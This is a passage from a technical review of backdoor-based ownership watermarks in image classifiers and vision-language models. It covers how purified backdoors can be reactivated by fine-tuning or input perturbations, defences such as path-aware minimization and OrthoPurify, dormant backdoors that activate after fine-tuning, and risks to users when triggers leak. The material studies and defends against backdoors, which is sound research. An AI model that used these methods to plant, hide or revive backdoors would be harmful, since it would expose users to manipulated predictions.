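The top two rows of the table are needed to interpret the result, because any network can learn a backdoor from enough triggered examples. A high success rate after retuning therefore would not by itself show that a model had retained anything from its earlier training. Min and colleagues chose the number of triggered images to keep the never-backdoored model's success rate low. They used five images for a small patch trigger and note that ten would have raised that rate significantly. The purified models' much faster learning must therefore come from something left over from their earlier training.

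For the second control, the researchers purified a backdoored model by training it on images that had the real trigger and correct labels. After retuning, it was about as resistant to the backdoor as the model that never had one, so a model that once had a backdoor doesn't always relearn it.

Even so, part of the backdoor may have remained. Training a network to give the right answer despite the trigger may teach it a new response that competes with the old one. The control shows that such training can prevent rapid relearning, but not whether it erases the old response or overrides it.

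None of these experiments retuned a model that had carried an ownership watermark. The results probably apply to watermarks triggered by a printed word, since retuning on a few stamped images can reactivate the response to all of them. But when the triggers are abstract images with random labels, a few examples give little information about the rest. To use fast relearning as evidence, an owner would also have to reveal some triggers and retune several unmarked models for comparison.

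### Reactivation through the inputs

Retuning requires control of the weights, which someone attacking a deployed model usually lacks. Min and colleagues changed the inputs instead. They trained a small network to add a faint perturbation to triggered images so that the purified model would respond to them as its retuned version does. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points.

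The attack needs only queries to the purified model when it is used, as Min and colleagues say, but preparing it requires the model's weights, because the attacker has to learn the disturbance from a retuned version of that model. When Min and colleagues tried disturbances on models purified with a different defence from the one they had prepared for, the average success rate was 32%.

The disturbance could have been an adversarial example that fools any network. An early version did fool clean models, so the researchers trained the disturbance not to work on a model purified with the true trigger. The final version had little effect on clean models or on pictures without the trigger. The result on pictures without the trigger is better evidence that the disturbance uses the old backdoor, because the researchers had already trained it not to work on a model that behaves like a clean one.

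### The path between two sets of weights

To see how the purified models differ, Min and colleagues mixed each one's weights with those of its backdoored original:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

Here $W_0$ is the backdoored model and $W_1$ the purified one, so $t = 0.5$ is an even mixture. For most defences, the attack success rate was already above 20% when the backdoored model made up slightly more than half of the mixture. For the model purified with the true trigger, the rate was still 2% or less at that point and began to rise only when the backdoored model made up over 80% of the mixture. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along the line between the two models.

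Min and colleagues conclude that the usual defences stop training too early. They stop as soon as the trigger no longer works, which leaves the model near the region where it does. Ngo and colleagues give a similar account of watermarks, but they think that gently fine-tuned models never left the original basin, whereas Min and colleagues place the purified models in a separate basin nearby. This difference may explain why ordinary images were enough to restore some watermarks, while Min and colleagues added triggered images to restore the backdoors.

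Retuning doesn't follow a straight line, so the measurement alone doesn't prove the explanation. The researchers tested the explanation more directly by designing a defence that pushes the model further along the line.

### Path-aware minimization

Their defence, path-aware minimization (PAM), starts from the backdoored model and uses clean images together with images that carry a rebuilt trigger, all with correct labels. If $W$ are the current weights and $W_d = W_0 - W$ points back to the backdoored model, the defender minimises

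$$\mathcal{L}\left(f\Big(W + \rho\,\frac{W_d}{\lVert W_d \rVert_2}; x\Big), y\right).$$

In each step, the defender takes the model a distance $\rho$ back along the line, where the backdoor still partly works. The defender calculates a correction for that model and applies it to the current one. Training therefore keeps pushing the weights away even after the trigger has stopped working on the current model.

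PAM does nearly the opposite of APP. An owner using APP looks for a nearby model without the watermark and restores the watermark, while a defender using PAM looks for a nearby model with the backdoor and removes the backdoor.

In the CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, PAM reduced the average success rate to 2.2%, and retuning raised it to only 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. PAM uses triggers rebuilt by BTI, but with BTI alone the rate returned to 92%, so the improvement likely comes from the extra distance along the path.

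Min and colleagues write that the average stays below 4.5% after retuning on all three of their datasets. Their detailed results are slightly worse, with an average of 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet and 14% for one of its backdoors. They also used a different $\rho$ for different backdoors on CIFAR-10, which a defender can't do without knowing the backdoor. They advise choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a limit such as 92%.

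PAM needs only the weights, some clean images and a rebuilt trigger, so a thief could use it to keep a removed watermark from coming back. Min and colleagues did not test this use. PAM would probably work best when the trigger is a printed word or a patch.

### Measuring what is still inside

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure a leftover backdoor without retraining the model. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares three networks: the backdoored model $A$, its purified version $D$ and a clean model $C$. It takes three steps to calculate:

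1. In each layer of $A$, they find the neurons whose activity changes most when an image carries the trigger.
2. They feed triggered images to all three networks and record the activity of those neurons.
3. They calculate how similar the activity in $D$ and in $C$ is to the activity in $A$, using a standard similarity measure called centered kernel alignment.

If $S_l(D,A)$ is the similarity between $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers, the coefficient is

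$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_l(D,A) - S_l(C,A)}{S_l(A,A) - S_l(C,A)}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. Zhu and colleagues found that it often stayed high after purification, even when the attack success rate was close to zero. It was notably high for FST, which makes sense because FST replaces the last layer and can break the connection between the backdoor's features and the preset class without removing the features.

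The zero point is questionable, however, because the purified model was derived from the backdoored one, while the clean model was trained separately. Related networks may respond alike in many neurons for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and this would raise the coefficient. A model purified with the true trigger, like the one Min and colleagues used, might be a fairer reference.

An owner with white-box access to a suspect model's weights could calculate the coefficient for it, since the owner has the watermarked original and the triggers and can train a clean model. A thief couldn't calculate it without the triggers. Zhu and colleagues did not apply the coefficient to ownership watermarks.

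### Altered triggers and the clean-model comparison

If part of the backdoor survives removal, a slightly different trigger might activate it. Zhu and colleagues searched for a small change to the original trigger that would work on any image. With access to the purified model's weights, they raised the success rate on CIFAR-10, averaged across six defences and seven backdoors, from 17% to 94%. With queries alone, they raised it to 60%.

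These averages somewhat exaggerate the recovery because one of the defences, Neural Cleanse, had left four of the seven backdoors working at 97% or more, so there was little to reactivate. A bigger problem is that the same search often succeeds on models that never had a backdoor. The table compares its success on defended models and on these clean models, averaged over the backdoors and defences.

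| Network and dataset | Clean, with weights | Purified, with weights | Clean, queries only | Purified, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the query attack worked almost as well on a clean model as on a purified one, so most of its success there seems to come from the usual vulnerability of image classifiers to adversarial examples. The difference between clean and purified models is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, which is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

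Zhu and colleagues also report that, when they had access to the weights, the success rate was usually higher when the coefficient was higher. FT-SAM, another fine-tuning defence, fits this pattern less well. Its coefficient was relatively low, yet altered triggers had an average success rate of 96% against it, about the same as against FST.

For an owner, an altered trigger that also fools unmarked models would be no better as proof than a forged one.

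### Removing the directions that carry a backdoor

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) look for the remains of a backdoor in the model's weights. Their method, OrthoPurify, is for models that describe images or answer questions about them. In the main experiments, the attacker planted a malicious backdoor while fine-tuning the adapter, which connects the image network to the language model. The backdoor made the model output a fixed phrase when an image contained the trigger.

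The fine-tuning update is $\Delta W = W_{\text{bd}} - W_{\text{pre}}$, where $W_{\text{pre}}$ are the public weights from before fine-tuning and $W_{\text{bd}}$ are the backdoored weights. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions and ranks them by how much of the update they account for. Yang and colleagues compared the main directions with those from harmless fine-tuning. Most lay within 30 degrees of a matching harmless direction, but a few, which they call hijacked, were more than 70 degrees away.

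A defender normally has no harmless version for comparison. Yang and colleagues make a rough one by fine-tuning the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. The result is far from a finished model, but after just two steps it identified nearly the same hijacked directions as a fully trained one. The defender puts these directions in the columns of a matrix $D$ and removes them:

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top.$$

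Multiplying by $DD^\top$ keeps only the part of the update along the hijacked directions, and the subtraction removes it. In the main tests, with two models, two tasks and six backdoors, the attack success rate fell to 0% every time. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left the success rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the choice of directions matters. Keeping only the hijacked directions left the backdoor mostly inactive, which suggests the backdoor also relies on the rest of the update.

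Each of the other defences left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the hijacked directions, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This fits the idea that a defence can suppress a backdoor's behaviour without removing the underlying mechanism.

Yang and colleagues also tried to plant two of the backdoors again. With as few as 50 poisoned examples, the backdoors regained high success rates in models cleaned by other methods, but they returned much more slowly in models cleaned by OrthoPurify. The comparison is less thorough than Min and colleagues' because it includes no model that never had a backdoor. CLP, one of the other methods, had left both backdoors working at least half of the time, so we can't learn much about relearning from its models. Fine-Pruning is the fairer comparison because it had reduced the two success rates to 0.6% and 3.7%.

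An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train the backdoor to follow the harmless directions more closely. When Yang and colleagues tested this, OrthoPurify still removed the backdoor, but only after they lowered the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees for the angle at which they call a direction hijacked.

The method could also help a thief targeting a fingerprinted version of a public model, because the thief can download $W_{\text{pre}}$. It wouldn't apply directly if the owner had trained the whole model privately. Yang and colleagues tested only malicious backdoors, and in all six of their main attacks, a trigger in the image made the model output the same phrase or add it to a normal answer. The results may not apply to a fingerprint whose trigger is a secret text prompt.

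### When clean fine-tuning wakes a backdoor

Many removal methods first damage the network and then repair it with clean data. The repair can slightly restore the backdoor. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with four malicious backdoors. Setting the weights most involved in the backdoor to zero reduced the attack success rate to 0% and clean accuracy to between 81% and 83%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images then raised accuracy to about 91%, but it also raised the attack success rate to between 1.7% and 7.6%.

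The return is small, and the lowest figure may mean very little. Before retuning, Min and colleagues' never-backdoored CIFAR-10 models had success rates of 0.2% to 2.2%, depending on the network and the trigger, so a rate of exactly zero partly reflects damage to the network. The 7.6% is stronger evidence of a return because it is above that range.

Lin and colleagues noticed that neurons in backdoored networks tend to have larger gradients than those in clean ones. They therefore added a penalty on the size of the gradient during the repair:

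$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \rVert_2.$$

This kept the success rate between 1.4% and 2.6% with about the same accuracy. The result concerns malicious backdoors, but a thief who repairs a damaged copy of a watermarked model faces a similar risk.

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to stay inactive in a published model until a user fine-tunes the model for a new task. Unlike the backdoors in the other cases, this one was never removed. While planting it, the attacker simulates ordinary fine-tuning on public images and prepares the weights so that later training completes the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's data or task.

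In tests on five image datasets, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 1% to above 99%. On one of those datasets, it lowered the success rate of a conventional patch backdoor from 91% to 4%. The low rate before fine-tuning makes it unlikely that the trigger would fool any network, but the main results don't include the success rate for a clean model after the same fine-tuning, a comparison that would have settled the question.

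The same idea might let an owner build a watermark that grows stronger when a thief fine-tunes the model. Li and colleagues did not test ownership watermarks, and their main experiments used only LoRA. A thief could retrain the whole network at a much higher learning rate to remove the watermark, and a backdoor trained with simulated fine-tuning might not survive that.

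## Whether any leftover backdoor is a security risk

A thief can stop once the owner is unable to prove the theft. People who use the stolen model have a different worry, because the watermark is a backdoor and may still work on some inputs. The argument that it endangers them has four steps:

1. An ownership watermark is a working backdoor.
2. Anyone who learns the trigger can cause the preset wrong answer on purpose.
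3. Partial removal makes the trigger work less often but doesn't disable it.
4. Retention low enough to defeat the owner's check may therefore still be high enough to harm users.

In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) call the backdoor in a watermarked model a "concealed threat", because an attacker may exploit it to get specific wrong predictions even though the model performs well on ordinary inputs. Min and colleagues warn that attackers may reactivate what remains of a backdoor even after a defence has brought its success rate close to zero, and that people often fine-tune such models for critical tasks.

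Neither paper makes the whole argument. Shao and colleagues discuss watermarks in general, and Min and colleagues discuss malicious backdoors that a defender has tried to remove. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that the trigger stays secret. Shafieinejad and colleagues set aside defences that block the use of a backdoor because, for a watermark, "the trigger set is never released". A 2020 review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, likewise bases the ownership claim on a backdoor that only the provider is supposed to know.

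The first two steps apply more strongly to the owner's own product, where retention is close to 100%. A thief who reduces retention to 5% makes the copy safer against this trigger than the model paying customers use. Those customers could run a backdoor defence, but that might destroy the owner's evidence. Aiken and colleagues point out that better backdoor defences make watermarks less effective.

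### Twenty attempts at 5%

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At 5% retention, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of triggering the backdoor at least once, even though 5% would look negligible in a table of results.

But attempts on an image classifier are rarely independent. A classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so sending one image 20 times amounts to a single attempt, and 5% retention means the trigger works on about five images in a hundred.

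The formula is more accurate for twenty different images, but only if the attacker picks them at random from the same mix as the test images. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the trigger still works on half of all truck pictures and on nothing else, so retention is again 5%. An attacker with 20 random truck pictures will almost certainly succeed at least once, while one with 20 cat pictures will always fail. If the attacker picks one class at random and takes all 20 pictures from it, the chance of at least one success is about 10%.

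Repeating the same input makes more sense with a language model that samples its replies, because the reply can change each time. The 64% would then be right if 5% is the chance that the backdoor works on each try, but not if it is the share of secret prompts that still work.

Someone with a copy of the model can test images in private and use one that works, so any retention above zero may be enough. The danger is smaller if the attacker needs a particular image misread at a particular moment, since they get only one try, or if the service locks users out after a few failures.

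### Comparing the leftover with an unmarked model

If retention has fallen to the clean-model rate, the trigger works no better than on a model that never had the watermark. Repeated attempts don't change this, because they would succeed just as often on the unmarked model. The table applies the formula to two earlier CIFAR-10 results: Aiken and colleagues' laundering of a content watermark and Xiao and colleagues' WRK attack on MEA-Defender.

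| Watermark | Retention after removal | Chance of a success in 20 attempts | Clean-model rate | Same chance for an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, after laundering | 1.4% | 25% | 5% | 64% |
| MEA-Defender, after WRK | 7.64% | 80% | 0.96% | 18% |

The laundered model is safer against its old trigger than an unmarked one, though the comparison favours it somewhat because 5% is the highest rate an unmarked network reached during training. But WRK leaves the rate above that of an unmarked network, even though the owner's check would fail.

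So the objection is correct about the trigger as it stands. But the backdoor may still be easy to restore, since Min and colleagues restored backdoors with a few triggered images that had little effect on a model that had never had one. Someone who can retrain a model freely could plant a new backdoor anyway, so the leftover would matter most if an attacker could slip only a few images into a user's fine-tuning data, too few to create a backdoor from scratch.

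### Which triggers could hurt somebody

Whether a trigger is a pattern or a fixed list of inputs largely determines what an attacker could do with it. *OVLA* (2023) makes the same distinction for ownership checks.

| Trigger | What somebody who knows it could do |
|---|---|
| Printed word or patch | Change the answer for pictures, and perhaps real objects, that they can mark |
| Fixed noise | Change the answer for picture files that they can edit |
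| Unrelated images of one kind | Submit new images of that kind |
| List of abstract images | Submit the images on the list |
| Ordinary images with wrong labels | Get those particular images misclassified |

The argument that a leftover backdoor is a security risk is strongest for pattern triggers, because the attacker can choose which picture the model gets wrong, though in Zhang and colleagues' scheme the pattern may work on only one class of pictures. The argument is weakest for abstract images. An attacker who learned all 100 of Adi and colleagues' triggers could make a classifier label an abstract image as an automobile, but nobody relies on the model to label such images correctly. The argument is similarly weak for a class-feature watermark.

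A fixed list of triggers could still be dangerous where the attacker only needs the system to accept an input. Suppose a face recogniser controls a door and one abstract image has an employee's name as its preset label. Anyone with that image could use it to open the door, unless the system first checks that the picture shows a face. One surviving trigger would be enough, even if average retention were low.

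### Clean models make mistakes too

Unmarked models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Zhu and colleagues could usually fool clean CIFAR-10 models when they had access to the weights. An attacker with that access has little use for a trigger that works on 5% of images.

A known trigger is more useful to someone without the weights. It requires no search or series of suspicious queries, and a printed patch may work on a physical object. An attacker with only one chance would still need the trigger to work fairly reliably, and the trigger for a leftover backdoor often doesn't.

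There is also some evidence that a planted backdoor makes adversarial examples easier to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence called a trapdoor honeypot, in which the defender plants a backdoor that needs only a very small trigger. An attacker searching for an adversarial example is then likely to find the backdoor by accident, because it is an easy way to change the model's output. The defender knows the trigger and can detect inputs that contain it.

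An ownership watermark with a small trigger might offer the same easy route to attackers who don't know the watermark exists, but without a detector to catch them. This inference is based on intact backdoors, and after a removal attack the route may be no easier than those in any classifier.

### Who could learn the trigger

The owner knows the trigger from the start. An honest owner has little reason to harm its customers, who already depend on it in many other ways. But people using a stolen copy may not know who the owner is, and the owner has a reason to want the thief's service to fail.

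Trusting the owner also means trusting other people for years. The owner must keep the triggers as long as a dispute is possible, so engineers who trained the model, administrators with access to the files and a later buyer of the company could all learn them without breaking into anything.

An ownership check reveals the trigger to others. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) defines verification for a watermarked dataset as a procedure that takes the suspect model, the trigger pattern and the target label, so whoever runs it has everything needed to attack the model. The service hosting the suspect model also receives the images carrying the trigger and can save them.

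If an owner sells the same watermarked model to many customers, revealing the trigger in one dispute puts all of them at risk. A watermarked dataset can put the backdoor in every model trained on it, including models whose developers had permission to use the data.

As a precaution, the owner can reveal only part of the trigger set. In *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022), the owner gives a trusted arbitrator some of the triggers and keeps the rest for later checks. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) describes triggers derived from a chain of secret codes, which the owner can reveal in stages, much as in Choi and colleagues' scheme. Partial disclosure limits the damage if the triggers are separate images, but if they share a pattern, a single marked image may expose all of them.

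*AGATE* (2025) describes a watermark for models that handle both images and text. The ownership check requires both the triggers and a private component that transforms the model's outputs, so leaked triggers alone are not enough to get around it. This protects the owner's claim but not the model's users. The first phase of the check still looks for an abnormal response to the triggers, and somebody with a leaked trigger could presumably cause that response.

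Keeping the whole design secret would weaken the watermark as proof of ownership. *Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (2022), in which a third party rebuilds the triggers from the owner's key, rejects hiding how triggers are made because a dishonest claimant could then present any input as proof. The judge needs to know where the triggers came from, but the model becomes less safe for its users as more people learn this.

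An attacker who has the model's weights may be able to reconstruct the trigger without being given it. *Authority Backdoor*, a 2025 paper, describes a backdoor that acts as a lock, so the model works properly only on inputs that carry the trigger. The trigger is a three-by-three-pixel pattern derived from a hardware fingerprint. The paper reports that an attacker who knew about the lock could reconstruct a working trigger, which restored accuracy to 91.84%. It also reports training a more robust version.

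Some watermarks are harder to reconstruct. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse failed to detect its watermark. A customised version flagged some watermarked models but identified the wrong classes, so an attacker using it would have looked for the wrong trigger.

Reconstructing the trigger seems most dangerous when an attacker has one copy of the model and wants to attack another. The attacker could search a stolen copy for the trigger, then use it against the owner's customers, whose copies still have the full watermark. Adversarial examples can also carry over between copies, but a planted trigger may work on more images.

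None of this is evidence that such attacks have happened. Shao and colleagues support their warning by citing research on backdoors. Their paper and the one by Min and colleagues warn most directly about the risk, but neither describes an incident in which someone misused an ownership watermark. The absence of reports is weak reassurance, because a victim might see only an unexplained wrong answer.

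### The same construction as attack and protection

Two papers from 2025 use one technique for both purposes. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses a small program that runs alongside an image classifier. The program looks for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. If it finds a valid one, it replaces the classifier's answer.

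To attack the model, the key holder hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of a picture's pixels, where people can't see them. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 92.29% when the signature was in the wrong place and 0.80% when it was in the right place. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%.

To watermark a model, the owner signs 100 pictures of handwritten digits and gives an auditor the pictures, their signatures and their preset labels. With the signatures, the model gave the preset label for every picture on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without the signatures, it gave the preset label for 14% of the pictures on CIFAR-10 and for none on ImageNet.

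This largely solves the disclosure problem. Someone who watches the check could reuse the signed pictures, but would have to forge a signature to turn any other picture into a trigger. The owner, or anyone who steals the key, could presumably still sign new pictures.

The researchers prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, provided the signature program stays in place. But a thief who has the files could delete that program, so the proof is of little use in the situation they describe, where someone obtains the model through malware or an insider. They acknowledge that their protections work only with black-box access, and that this watermark alone doesn't stop extraction. Easy deletion does benefit users, because it leaves no partly working backdoor in the weights.

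*Bloodroot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses an audio watermark as a backdoor trigger. AudioSeal, an existing model, adds a barely audible mark to recordings so that people can later trace them. The researchers marked 1% of the training recordings for a speech recogniser and relabelled them as the word "left". With a ten-word vocabulary, the recogniser then output "left" for about 95% of marked recordings. A data owner could use this behaviour to show that somebody had trained on the recordings, and an attacker could use it to control the recogniser. The paper calls this a "dual-use property".

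Developers design audio watermarks to be hard to hear and to survive compression and noise, which also makes them good backdoor triggers. In tests, filtering out high frequencies reduced the success rate to 45% for the original watermark and 53% for a fine-tuned version, while three other kinds of trigger fell below 10%. With either version of the watermark, an attacker would have a 69% to 78% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts.

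The attacker in *Bloodroot* has to put the marked recordings into the training data first, so the paper doesn't show that anyone can exploit an existing ownership watermark. But it suggests that an owner who makes triggers with a widely available marking tool should worry about who else has the tool.

### Watermarks that leave the answers correct

Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the wrong answer. In their method, a trigger image keeps its true label, and the watermark is in how much each part of the image contributes to that label. The owner reads it as follows:

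1. The owner divides the trigger image into $k$ parts, one for each bit of the watermark.
2. The owner makes many copies of the image, blanks out a random selection of parts in each and sends the copies to the model.
3. The owner records the probability that the model gives to the correct class for each copy.
4. The owner fits a linear model that estimates how much each part raises or lowers this probability.
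5. A positive estimate counts as $+1$ and a negative one as $-1$. The owner compares the resulting pattern with the one planted during training.

If the rows of $M$ record which parts were visible in each copy and $v$ contains the probabilities, the estimates are

$$W = (M^\top M + \lambda I)^{-1} M^\top v,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps them stable. To plant the watermark, the owner fine-tunes the model with the correct labels and an extra loss term that gives each estimate the right sign. The planted pattern in the image experiments was a small picture of the letters "AI".

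Someone who learned the trigger image could use it to read or imitate the ownership check, but not to get a wrong answer from the model. The argument that a leftover backdoor is a security risk therefore starts from a false premise, however much of the watermark survives removal.

On CIFAR-10, a 1,024-bit watermark on a noise image lowered accuracy from 90.54% to 90.39%, and the owner could read every bit. But a "harmless" watermark can still noticeably worsen a model's performance. In GPT-2, a small language model, a 128-bit watermark raised perplexity on one dataset from 43.33 to 51.09.

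Shao and colleagues also compare their method with backdoor-based watermarks using a "harmless degree", the accuracy on ordinary test images and triggers together, counting only true labels as correct. With 1,024 triggers, their method scores about ten points higher on CIFAR-10. Almost all of this gap comes from the number of triggers, because a backdoor-based watermark deliberately trains the model to mislabel them, and in the reported results each mislabeled trigger lowers the score by a hundredth of a point.

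The score is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a leftover backdoor is. With 1,024 triggers, a printed patch lowers it by 10.24 points and a set of unrelated images lowers it by 10.21, although an attacker could put the patch on other pictures. A better measure would be how often someone who knows the trigger can change the model's answer for a new image, compared with the same attempt on an unmarked model.

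The method's resistance to removal is also less certain than its harmlessness. When an attacker planted a second watermark of the same kind in an image classifier, 89.9% of the original bits remained, and accuracy fell from 75.72% to 69.18%. When the attacker knew the pattern but not the trigger image and tried to unlearn it, 88.8% remained. Half the bits would match by chance, so these are strong results. But the main tests don't include REFIT or Dehydra. A host could also try to recognise and block hundreds of partly blanked copies of one image.

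*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) also aims to be harmless, but it protects datasets. As its name suggests, the watermark doesn't direct marked inputs to one chosen class. An attacker could still cause errors but would have less control over the wrong answer. This would help more with a face recogniser, where an intruder needs to match a particular person, than with a road-sign classifier, where almost any wrong answer could cause an accident.
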